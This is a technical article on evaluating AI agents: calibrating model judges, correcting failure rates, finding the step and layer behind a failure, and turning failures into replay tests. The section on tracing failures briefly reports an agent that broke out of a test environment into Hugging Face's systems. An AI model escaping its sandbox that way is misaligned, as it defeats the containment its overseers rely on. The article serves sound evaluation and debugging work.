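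Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* adds that a judge should point to the passage its verdict is based on, so a person can check the verdict without reading the whole trace. It also recommends recording the judge's model, prompt and rubric as one version and recalibrating when the judge model or the mix of tasks changes.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of a judge when most runs pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

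$$
\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}
$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader gave the same share of passes but at random. In an example from Jarmak, two graders each pass 90 of 100 runs and agree on 90. Chance alone would give $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$, so

$$
\kappa=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx0.44
$$

Two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time, and their kappa is undefined.

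A model judge can agree with a person on most runs and still miss most of the bad ones. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, uses one model judge to check whether the program playing the user behaved properly. The judge agreed with a person on 77 of 100 runs, but a judge that passed every run would have agreed on 90. It caught 4 of the 10 bad runs, and its kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.14. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a code check with a judge and reports 77.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.09.

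### How well judges do on agent traces

The benchmark's other judge, which decides whether the agent completed its task, did much better. Three experts labeled 100 runs and judged 56 of them failures by majority vote. They agreed with one another on 89% of runs on average (kappa 0.78). The researchers then tried four models as the judge.

| Judge | Agreement | κ | Failed runs passed (of 56) | Successful runs failed (of 44) |
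|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.71 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 2 | 18 |

The Qwen and Claude judges have almost the same kappa but make opposite mistakes. A team looking for silent failures would prefer Claude, because Qwen missed five times as many. Qwen also seemed to favor Qwen agents, scoring them 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, compared with only 1.3 points higher for other agents.

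These judges received written completion criteria and a list of database changes, which are rarely available in live traffic. Extra information isn't always enough, though. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, even a judge with the full task specification stayed below the 0.65 limit.

Results from web tasks are worse but older. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), no judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge called successful had failed according to human labels. Some of those labels are doubtful. An expert working on *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) rechecked 30 runs that the benchmark's annotators had marked as successes and rejected 8. In one of the 8, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

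A stronger judge doesn't necessarily help. Verma and colleagues had six models grade planned tool calls and compared their grades with those of a reference scorer written in code. When requests were ambiguous and the judges couldn't see the correct plan, the six models' rates of agreement with the scorer were within about 4 points of one another for any given agent. The paper describes a ceiling of 77% to 82% on agreement for all the judges. The ceiling is partly due to the prompt, which told judges to give full marks by default. When the researchers changed the default to half marks, agreement rose by up to 1 point for the three strongest agents and by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest.

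Having judges vote doesn't help much either. The panel of six did no better than its best member, and in Mohammadi's test, three votes from one model took three times as long as a single verdict with no measurable gain. Judges often make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

A judge that flags 9% of runs has not shown that 9% of runs are bad. Two numbers from the test set are needed to interpret the figure. Sensitivity is the share of bad runs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good runs that it passes. The flagged runs consist of detected failures and false alarms:

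$$
\text{flagged rate}=\text{sensitivity}\times\text{true rate}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true rate})
$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$
\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}
$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. With a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.95 and 9% of runs flagged,

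$$
\text{true rate}=\frac{0.09+0.95-1}{0.80+0.95-1}=\frac{0.04}{0.75}\approx5.3\%
$$

Out of 1,000 runs, about 53 are bad, and the judge flags 43 of them. It also flags about 47 of the 947 good runs, or 5%. Fewer than half of its 90 flags are therefore correct, even though it classifies 94% of all runs correctly. Good runs are so common that even a 5% error rate on them produces more flags than the bad runs do.

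The estimate of 5.3% is itself uncertain, because the team measured sensitivity and specificity on a limited number of labeled runs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for this. Without its adjustments for small samples, the standard error is

$$
\frac{1}{S_e+S_p-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-r)^2S_p(1-S_p)}{m_g}+\frac{r^2S_e(1-S_e)}{m_b}}
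$$

where *p* is the flagged rate, *r* the corrected rate, $S_e$ the sensitivity, $S_p$ the specificity, *n* the number of runs judged, and $m_g$ and $m_b$ the numbers of good and bad runs labeled by hand.

If the judge graded 10,000 runs and people labeled 200 good and 50 bad ones, the standard error would be 2.0 percentage points. The 95% interval would run from about 1.4% to 9.3%, or from 0.6% to 9.0% with the adjustments. Having the judge grade more runs would hardly narrow the interval, because over 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity. Labeling 1,000 good runs instead of 200 would cut the interval's width roughly in half.

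The team might get a more precise estimate without the judge. If people labeled 250 random runs and counted the failures, the margin of error would be about 2.8 points either way, compared with 4.0 for the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues work out when each method is more precise. On one benchmark of human preferences, none of the seven judges they tested beat direct labeling, while on an easier benchmark GPT-4.1-mini did. A judge is still useful for picking out individual runs, and a team can reuse the calibration on later traffic if the judge's error rates stay the same.

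Bootstrapping is another way to get an interval, and it works better with related runs. The team separately resamples the judged runs, the labeled good runs and the labeled bad runs, with replacement, then recalculates the corrected rate. It repeats both steps thousands of times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses much the same method for a judge that compared comments in scientific reviews, but resamples whole papers instead of single comments because comments on one paper resemble each other. A team that ran the same task ten times should likewise resample whole tasks.

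### When the correction fails

The denominator is zero if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, as they do for a judge that guesses. When the sum is just above 1, small errors in either number cause large errors in the result. The formula can also give a negative rate. If the judge in the example had flagged only 4% of runs, fewer than its expected false alarms, the corrected rate would be −1.3%. A negative rate can occur by chance when failures are rare, or because the specificity estimate is wrong.

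The formula does not help when a gate flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that in their batch, which had 23 defects and no flags, the corrected rate would be zero or less at any specificity.

The choice of labeled runs can also bias the result. If the team finds its bad runs by reading only those the judge flagged, the judge will appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, because the labeled set contains none of the failures the judge missed. The labeled failures have to come from a random sample of runs or from a method that doesn't depend on the judge.

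Comparing two versions of an agent is riskier still, because the new version may fail in ways that the judge detects less often. Suppose a new refund agent fails in 8% of runs instead of 5.3%, but its errors are subtler and the judge's sensitivity drops to 0.40. The judge flags 7.8% of runs. Anyone who still assumes a sensitivity of 0.80 will calculate a failure rate of 3.7% and conclude that the new version is better.

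Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data from exam questions, not agent runs. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 on one model's biology answers and 1.09 on another's. When the models shared a calibration, the correction could rank the worse one first with high confidence. Fiedler advises measuring the judge separately on each model and reporting the sum and how much it differs between models.

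An alternative called PPI++ starts from the failure rate in a hand-labeled sample and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's results on the full set of runs and on the sample. In Fiedler's simulations it remained much more reliable when the judge was weak, but it needs new labels for every version. That seems reasonable for most teams, since somebody should be reading a random sample of each version's traces anyway.

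### Scores that changed after someone read the traces

Calibration can reveal a weak judge, but even with a good judge, a score can be wrong if the grading code, the task or the harness is at fault. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after evaluators repaired a grader that had rejected correct answers and switched to a less constrained harness. Regrading the original runs before changing the harness would have shown how much of the gain came from each change.

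Anthropic mentions a similar fault in tests by METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The instructions for some tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. As a result, models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

Faults can also make a model look better than it is. Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, tested a newer model as a data analyst, and it beat its predecessor by nine points. According to Arize, Buleandra was about to send the result to Anthropic's researchers but read the transcripts first. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This is often sensible, but here it also happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

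A perfectly calibrated judge would have reported the same nine points, because the newer model did complete more tasks under those conditions. Only a comparison of the two models' traces showed why. A team can correct a grading fault by regrading saved traces, but this repair also required new runs. A harness fault changes what the agent does next, so the old traces can't show how the older model would have done without it.

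## Tracing a failure to a step and a layer

When a run fails a check, reviewers have to find the step that went wrong, and developers have to know which layer to repair. The half refund is an easy case because its trace has only nine spans below the top one. But after an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that each pass over the record turned up evidence that earlier passes had missed.

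### Two definitions of the decisive step

The step where a failure becomes visible is often the wrong one to repair. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the final failure symptom, such as a wrong final answer, from the decisive step, which may come much earlier. Researchers agree on that distinction but not on how to choose the decisive step.

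*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the most common definition of the step at fault: the earliest error whose correction would make the run succeed. Chen and colleagues instead choose the earliest step at which failure is inevitable. If a later component is supposed to catch an error, the run is still recoverable after the error, so they blame the step where that component misses it.

The two definitions give different results when a verifier overlooks a false fact. Suppose a research agent writes at step 4 that a warranty lasts three years, although its source gives two. A verifier instructed to compare every figure with its source approves the draft at step 6, and the customer gets the wrong answer at step 7.

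| Definition | Decisive step | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error whose correction saves the run | 4, the research agent | Improve how the agent reads its sources |
| Last missed chance of recovery | 6, the verifier | Make the verifier open the source |

Correcting either step would have made this run succeed. The second definition makes sense if the team built the verifier because it expects research agents to make some mistakes. But a verifier can't catch every error, and a team that only repairs the verifier won't fix the source of the errors. Recording both steps is usually worthwhile.

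Other rules fall in between. AgentRx, a benchmark of failed agent runs, selects the first error that no later step fixes, which would be step 4 here. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) breaks ties by choosing the first point that blocks recovery rather than the earliest deviation.

Sometimes correcting a single step isn't enough. If the agent had also got the product's name wrong, correcting the warranty alone would still leave a wrong answer. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a decisive set as the smallest group of steps that would give the right result if corrected together.

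People also disagree about individual traces. When three experts independently labeled TraceElephant's failures, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the responsible component. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion, but an automatic method that disagrees with the final label may still be right.

For the half refund, the earliest error is `get_order`'s response at step 1. If the system prompt required the model to compare the list with `item_count` before paying, Chen and colleagues' definition would point to step 3, where the model requested the $60 payment.

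### One judge for the whole trace

The simplest automatic method is to give a model judge the task and the whole trace and ask which step caused the failure. In one variant, the judge gets the steps one at a time. In another, the judge picks the half of the trace that contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

Judges often pick a step later than the one where the failure began. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to downstream contamination. In one example, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its failed attempts to recover look much worse than the click, which seems harmless.

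Whole-trace judges often come close to the faulty step even when they miss it. In tests by Deng and colleagues on Who&When, a benchmark of failures in teams of agents, they named the exact step in 15% to 18% of traces and came within three steps of it in 61% to 73%. That may be good enough for a reviewer who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

A judge reading a long trace can also settle on a plausible explanation before it has read everything. Raj and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied this problem in September 2026. They collected 50 failed runs of Claude Code in a benchmark called MegaRCA-Mix, and people labeled the first consequential error in each. The records have a median length of 286,000 tokens and include settings, logs and grader output as well as the agent's steps.

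The judge could open these files with tools. After its first answer, the researchers continued the session for three more turns. They either asked it only to reconsider or used a prompt they call Continual Search, in which they asked it to challenge its answer and, on MegaRCA-Mix, to open every file it hadn't yet read.

| Benchmark and median length | Judge | First answer | After reconsidering | After Continual Search |
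|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix, 286,000 tokens | Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| MegaRCA-Mix, 286,000 tokens | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| AgentRx, 7,200 tokens | Opus 4.8 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| AgentRx, 7,200 tokens | GPT-5.5 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.241 |
| Who&When, 2,400 tokens | Opus 4.8 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Who&When, 2,400 tokens | GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |

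The MegaRCA-Mix figures are F1 scores for how well the judge identified the categories of fault. They fall when it names a wrong category or misses a right one. The other figures are the share of traces in which the judge named the exact step.

Opus 4.8 may have improved on MegaRCA-Mix with Continual Search because it had initially stopped reading too early. It had opened 70.5% of the relevant material by its first answer and 98.5% by its last, compared with 75.6% when asked only to reconsider. But GPT-5.5 improved just as much when asked only to reconsider, so unread files can't fully explain the gains. Continual Search also gave Opus no improvement on the longest third of the records.

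On the short traces, the judge had usually read everything the first time, and more turns mainly led it to change its answer. GPT-5.5's correct answers on Who&When fell from 65 to 55 out of 126. On AgentRx they fell by two out of 29, too few to mean much. A sensible rule is to log which files the judge opens and stop adding turns once it has read them all.

### Judging each span

A team can also have a judge assess each span separately and combine the verdicts. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores every model call from 1 to 5 for following instructions and for sound reasoning, and every tool call for doing what it was meant to do. A low score fails the span, and by default one failed span also fails every span above it.

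Some faults show up only across several spans, so additional judges assess the agent as a whole. In one run, an agent had to find two measurements in a video and invented them instead. The span judges caught the invented measurements and a malformed tool call but missed the irrelevant searches and the repeated failed calls. The agent-level judges caught everything except the malformed call.

Madvil and colleagues tested the system on TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark in which people marked 841 errors in 148 traces. TRAIL labels every error, while most attribution benchmarks label only the decisive error, which *DCFA* (2026) describes as the most useful place to make a repair. Both methods in the next table use GPT-5.4.

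| TRAIL traces | Measure | Span by span | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks | Localization accuracy | 0.823 | 0.292 |
| Coding tasks | Localization accuracy | 0.860 | 0.070 |
| Research tasks | F1 for error categories | 0.547 | 0.434 |
| Coding tasks | F1 for error categories | 0.698 | 0.504 |

Localization accuracy is the share of a method's flagged spans that people had also marked, so it doesn't count missed errors. TRAIL has 5.7 errors per trace on average, so a method that found one error in each trace and flagged nothing else would score a perfect 1.0 while missing about 82% of the errors. The F1 scores count missed categories, and the advantage on those scores is much smaller. Shorter prompts do have a real advantage, because 6% of the research traces and 23% of the coding traces didn't fit in GPT-5.4's context window.

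The authors work for Deepchecks, which sells agent-evaluation software of this kind, so an independent test would be welcome. Comparing the results with Scale AI's is no substitute, because the two papers calculate joint accuracy on TRAIL differently. Both count a prediction as correct only if it has the right span and the right category. But Raj and colleagues report the share of the errors people marked, which is at most 0.207, while Madvil and colleagues report the share of the errors their system predicted, which is 0.616 and 0.638.

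TRAIL's labels aren't fully consistent. In one trace, a model repeatedly called a scrolling tool with malformed arguments. Annotators put the error on the tool's span at steps 4 and 5 and on the model's span at steps 6 and 7, although the model had written the bad arguments every time.

A span judge would have a fair chance of catching the half refund, because the mismatched count and list are in the same span.

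### Following dependencies between steps

A bad span may contain the original error or only repeat an earlier one. FALAT and DeFA try to tell these cases apart by working out which steps used each step's results.

Rafi and colleagues' method, FALAT, first has a model write down how the task should go. The model gets the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the failed answer, but none of the steps in between, so the agent's flawed reasoning can't influence it. FALAT then compares the trace with this expectation, picks out suspicious steps, and labels the relation between each earlier and later one:

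| Relation | What FALAT does |
|---|---|
| The later step builds on the earlier one | Traces an inherited error back to the earlier step |
| The later step introduces a new error | Keeps the later step as a possible source |
| The later step corrects the earlier one | Drops the earlier step if its error goes no further |
| The later step repeats the earlier one | Usually drops the repetition |
| No later step uses the earlier result | Usually drops the earlier step |
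| The steps don't affect each other | Passes no blame between them |

It keeps up to three candidate steps, asks a model whether correcting each one would produce the right answer, and then rechecks the steps next to the one it chose.

DeFA builds a similar graph and traces suspected errors back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one trace, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. Step 12 retrieved a table that included *Demon Slayer*, step 16 left the film out of the comparison, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table was right and the count followed from the comparison, so DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

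In the half-refund case, the false email depends on the payment, which depends on the order response, so the chain leads back to `get_order`. The call to `get_policy` returned the right rule and did not contribute to the error.

Both methods use a model to predict what would happen if a step were different. They don't rerun the agent to check, so a convincing explanation can still be wrong.

### Re-running from a suspect step

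The direct test is to restore the run to just before the suspect step, replace that step's output with a corrected one, and let the agent continue. If the run now succeeds repeatedly, correcting that step was at least one way to prevent the failure.

The correction may use only information that the agent had at that point. If a reviewer pastes the right answer into the last step, the run will succeed whatever went wrong before, so the test won't show which step caused the failure. In the half refund, a reviewer can fairly correct step 3 to a request for the missing items, but not to a payment of $120, because the model had received only two of the four prices.

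Chen and colleagues had a GPT-4o agent use TraceElephant traces to propose which step was likely decisive, then re-run the system from the proposed steps to test them. Accuracy in naming the decisive step rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

One likely reason is that reruns mostly confirm or reject steps already under suspicion, so they don't help much if the right step isn't among them. Another is how TraceElephant defines the right answer. In the warranty example, correcting the research agent at step 4 makes the run succeed, but under TraceElephant's rule the fault lies with the verifier at step 6. A good experiment could therefore lead to an answer that is scored as wrong on the benchmark.

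### Current results on Who&When

Who&When started much of this research in 2025 and is still the usual benchmark for comparing methods. It contains 126 failure traces from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 longer traces from hand-built systems. The next table gives the share of traces in which each method identified the exact step that caused the failure.

| Method | Model | Generated teams | Hand-built systems |
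|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Direct prompting | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Direct prompting | Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The first and third rows come from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues. Their method, SOAP, uses a small model's internal activity to score how suspicious each step is, and passes part of each later step's score back to the steps it relied on. The direct-prompting results come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

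Deng and colleagues report only a combined figure for the two groups, 52.7% with GLM-5.2. Weighting GPT-5.6 Terra's results by group size gives about 47%, so the elaborate method beats a plain prompt by only about 6 points. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and prompts. The percentages in Zheng and colleagues' study are also consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 traces. If those are the sizes, one hand-built trace moves a score by 3.6 points.

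These results are much better than GPT-4o's, but the best methods still miss about half of the decisive steps. This is partly because the benchmark's traces record only outputs, which leaves some failures ambiguous.

On 300 text traces from Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, DeFA scored 80.3%, while judges that read the whole trace scored about 70%. These runs average 7.5 steps and contain known errors that were inserted deliberately, so they are probably easier to diagnose than a long run that failed on its own. For now, automatic methods are best used to suggest a few steps for a reviewer to check first. Jarmak also advises keeping humans in control of assigning causes.

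### Taxonomies of faults

Developers can identify the right step and still repair the wrong layer. Taxonomies, or sets of fault categories, are meant to help with this, but many describe how the agent misbehaved and give little information about where the fault was.

TRAIL has more than 20 categories, grouped under reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination. Some categories overlap. In one trace, annotators marked the same model call as both "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance" because the model had skipped a search and answered from memory. AgentRx has nine categories plus "Inconclusive", with a checklist for each. The checklists separate faults that different people would fix, such as a badly formed tool call and an unreachable service.

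Neither taxonomy has a category that fits the half refund well. AgentRx's "System Failure" requires an explicit connection error. The closest category in both is misinterpretation of a tool's output, which AgentRx extends to agents that consider only part of a response. A shop that filed its half refunds there would probably conclude from the monthly count that it needed a better model.

*Model or Harness?*, an earlier 2026 paper by Raj, Gupta and colleagues, offers a taxonomy that fits this problem better. Each diagnosis specifies the two components between which the failure occurred, the side at fault, and the type of failure. The side at fault can be the model, harness, tool, environment or grader, among others. In the half refund example, the failure occurred between the tool and the model, and the tool was at fault.

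Scale AI instructs its judge that if something outside the model is broken, the fault lies there even if the agent also handled it badly. The fault therefore stays with `get_order`, even though the model failed to notice `item_count: 4`. This rule can conflict with Chen and colleagues' definition, under which the model would be at fault if checking the count was its job.

One MegaRCA-Mix case shows how easily a judge can blame the model for a fault in the environment. An agent had to schedule an event, email a friend, and reschedule if the friend couldn't come. It waited 180 seconds for a reply, got none, and stopped. The judge first concluded that the agent had given up too soon, because the wait had taken only about three real seconds. It then checked the settings and a log and found that the simulator runs on its own clock. The agent had waited the full 180 simulated seconds, but the environment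 had never delivered the reply.

That case was not unusual. In its first answers, Opus 4.8 recognized only 5% of the faults in the benchmark, such as a grader that didn't match the instructions. After one turn of Continual Search, it recognized 50% with no false alarms, but still misclassified the other half.

### Changing one layer at a time

A judge's opinion about the layer is only a hypothesis. To test it, the team restores the failing case's starting data, changes one layer, and leaves everything else alone. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) states the condition formally for two versions of a harness, $H_a$ and $H_b$, each made up of several components. Component *j* is isolated if

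$$
H_a^{(j)}\neq H_b^{(j)},\qquad H_a^{(i)}=H_b^{(i)}\ \text{ for all } i\neq j.
$$

The task, environment, model, starting record, sampling settings and random seed must also be the same. A company that rents its model often can't fix the seed, so it has to repeat each run.

| Layer | What to change | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Serve the full response instead of the truncated one | The wrapper, not the tool, may have lost the data |
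| Environment | Correct the record in the database | Other tools may read the same record |
| Model | Use another model with the same prompt and tools | A stronger model may make up for a broken tool |
| Harness | Go back to the previous version | One release may contain several changes |
| Grader | Grade the saved runs again with a corrected grader | The agent needs no new runs, since only the verdict can change |

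Repeated runs matter because an unchanged agent can fail a task once and pass it the next time. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses. On 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same agent changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks at the median, and swapping the harness also changed 13%. If a failed task passes after a single harness swap, the difference could therefore easily be due to chance rather than a fault in the old harness.

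Every run also has to start from the same task. *ProbeAgent* (2026) found that agents using Claude Sonnet 5 timed out in 46% of runs with one harness and in 12% to 13% with three others. The software created new tasks as it went along, so the four harnesses didn't all face the same ones. The harness may have caused the extra timeouts, but the difference in tasks could also explain them.

### Reading the result for the half refund

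Suppose the shop runs the four-item order ten times with the truncated response and ten times with the full one, changing nothing else. The agent pays the wrong amount in nine of the runs with the truncated response and one of the runs with the full one. If truncation made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 900 such experiments.

The truncated response therefore causes most of the failures on this order. The experiment doesn't show whether `get_order` or its wrapper removed the items, but the saved raw response does. If nobody saved it, the team can pass a full raw response through the wrapper and count the items in the output.

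The two exceptions are also worth examining. In the successful run with two items, the model may have compared the items with the count and requested the rest, which would show that it can recover. The failure with all four items must have another cause, perhaps an addition error, which fixing `get_order` won't remove.

Now suppose the shop repeats the experiment with a second model. These invented results give the number of wrong refunds in ten runs.

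| | Truncated response | Full response |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 9 | 1 |
| Second model | 2 | 1 |

Changing the model cuts the failures from 9 to 2, and repairing the tool's response cuts them from 9 to 1. Most of the failures need both a short list and a model that doesn't check it, so removing either one prevents them. It would therefore be meaningless to attribute 78% of the failures to the model and 89% to the tool.

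A swap shows which repairs would work, but a successful change of model doesn't prove that the old model was at fault. The shop should still repair `get_order`, because other programs may use it and even the second model sometimes accepts the short list.

### Causes shared by two layers

Failures in real agents can also depend on both the model and the harness. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the OpenCode harness than in two others on 445 tasks. The gap was associated with replies that reached the output length limit, which OpenCode doesn't continue. A model that wrote shorter replies would rarely reach the limit, and a harness that continued the cut-off replies would avoid the problem. With another model, on harder tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of those two harnesses.

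Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested many such pairings. On a benchmark of office-style work lasting several days, Kimi K2.7 scored 11.96 out of 100 in the Codex harness and 70.36 in OpenCode. Other models' scores show that the problem was the combination of Kimi K2.7 and Codex, not Codex alone. On the same tasks, MiniMax M3 and a Qwen model scored 58.49 and 61.21 in Codex.

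They measure how unusual a pairing is with an interaction residual:

$$
\Delta_{m,h}=v_{m,h}-v_{m,\cdot}-v_{\cdot,h}+v_{\cdot,\cdot}
$$

Here $v_{m,h}$ is the share of runs in which model *m* with harness *h* finishes normally and produces something a grader can assess. A dot stands for the average over all models or all harnesses. If the model and the harness contributed independently, $\Delta$ would be zero. Kimi in a harness called Pi finished normally 8.7 percentage points more often than expected from the two averages.

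*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) recommends that anyone comparing models either keep the harness fixed or vary it deliberately. Keeping it fixed takes fewer runs, but the result holds only for that harness. To find out whether two layers share a cause, a team has to test all four combinations, as in the refund table.

### When the verdict should be "unresolved"

Benchmarks usually require the judge to give an answer. For example, Who&When's standard prompt instructs the judge to choose one agent even if none made an obvious mistake. A team repairing its own agent has no reason to force an answer, since a wrong diagnosis can lead developers to work on the wrong layer and leave the fault in place.

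The Kimi result is a good candidate for "unresolved", because the evidence supports a problem with the pairing of model and harness but nothing more specific. Zhang and colleagues had a plausible explanation for its low scores in Codex and Pi: the model sometimes planned an action in its reasoning but never issued the call. This happened in 6.75% of its Codex runs and 40.5% of its Pi runs, and never in the two harnesses where it did well. But within both Codex and Pi, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so the missing calls can't explain a gap of 58 points.

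Missing evidence is the most common reason to leave a case open. The trace may contain only the agent's outputs, or the provider may hide the model's reasoning. An outside service may have changed since the failure, which rules out a fair rerun. Sometimes the failure does not recur. If the agent fails in 1 of 10 unchanged runs and 0 of 10 changed ones, the change may have had no effect.

In other cases the facts are clear and only the responsibility is in doubt. Suppose a tool isn't documented to return complete lists, and the system prompt doesn't require the model to check them. Experiments can show that changing either the documentation or the prompt would help, but they can't settle which layer is responsible for the check. The team should decide that and write it down.

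An unresolved case should still list the possible causes and the evidence that would distinguish them. An entry such as "Tool or wrapper, raw response not saved" is useful because it shows that the harness needs to save raw responses. The shop can also stop payments on incomplete lists before it knows whether the tool or the wrapper lost the items.

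## Turning recorded failures into regression tests

After repairing its refund agent, the shop needs a test that will fail if anyone breaks it again. The test has to give the harness the short `get_order` response again, using the only copy, which is in the trace, and check that the harness compares the list of items with `item_count`. Repeating the customer's request and requiring a $120 refund isn't enough, because `get_order` now returns all four items and the run will probably pass even without that comparison.

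Few teams seem to turn recorded failures into regression tests. Huo and colleagues observe that developers inspect traces while debugging but rarely write automated assertions for what they check.

### Why running the task again is a poor test

Repeating a failed request can mislead a team even before any repair, because the model may sample different tokens and the outside world may have changed. When Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran one failed web task in *Repair or Resample?*, Wikipedia's API rejected a request that it had answered normally the first time.

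Even a small chance of variation at each model call makes a long run unlikely to repeat exactly. If each call had a 95% chance of leading to the same next action, a run of 29 calls (the Magentic-One average in TraceElephant) would repeat exactly only 23% of the time. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran an agent three times on each of 50 invented data problems. The agent reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

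A failure is more repeatable than the steps that lead to it. Luan and colleagues took 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems, all using the same model at temperature 0, and reran each task three times from the beginning. The same kind of failure recurred 68% of the time, and 41% of the original failures recurred in all three reruns. However, these were hard web tasks, and the systems had failed at least 536 of 600 attempts. A failure that occurs once in twenty runs would be much harder to reproduce.

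Failed runs can also pass when rerun without any repair, as 6.9% did within three fresh attempts. In one of these, the agent had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. It never obtained the weather data, guessed 30% from general patterns, and passed. The researchers also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once.

Serving the early part of a run from a recording raised the reproduction rate from 68% to 81%, and the share of failures that recurred all three times from 41% to 52%. The gain was about 10 percentage points when the recording covered two or three steps, and 26 points when it covered at least nine.

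### Record and replay

Programmers have tested ordinary software with recordings of past runs for years. VCR.py's *Usage* page describes a Python library that saves the web responses a program receives and returns them when the test runs again. Temporal's *Safely deploying changes to Workflow code* describes a similar check for long-running workflows, in which developers run new code against the recorded histories of past runs before releasing it.

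*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) adapts the idea to agents. A developer marks each boundary, a point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. Each time a run crosses a boundary, Chronicle saves an envelope with the input, the output, and details such as the model version and sampling settings. It removes secrets before saving anything.

Chronicle identifies each envelope by name and occurrence. In the half refund, the first tool call would be `get_order[1]`, with the order number as its input and `item_count: 4` and two prices as its output. An envelope doesn't record the work done inside the boundary, so it can faithfully replace that work only if the output depends solely on the recorded input. A tool that also reads the clock or a database may return a different output today for the same input.

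During a replay, the software handles each crossing roughly as follows.

```
cross(name, input):
    count[name] = count[name] + 1
    k = count[name]
    if name[k] is in the live set:
        run the current code on the input and return its output
    if the record has no envelope name[k]:
        stop with an error
    return the output saved in envelope name[k]

at the end:
    if the run crossed a recorded boundary too few times:
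        stop with an error
```

In full replay, no boundary crossing runs live, so every outside response comes from the record. The code between the boundaries still runs, so full replay can expose a bug in, for example, the code that builds the prompt. In cut-point replay, the developer chooses some crossings to run live with new code, and the record supplies the responses for the others.

The check counts crossings by name. If new code makes the same calls in a different sequence, the counts still match and the replay continues with the wrong responses. The counts also match if the new code asks for a different order number. Luan and colleagues' replay system is stricter because it compares the content and position of every request and stops at the first mismatch. Both approaches depend on developers marking every boundary that can vary.

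### Results from six incidents

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six recorded incidents, each with a model call, a tool call and another model call. In one, the order tool received a request to sell about $1,000 of stock, read the number as a count of shares and sold about $190,000 worth. The cut-point test replayed the first model call from the record and ran the order tool and the last model call live. It passed only if the tool blocked the sale.

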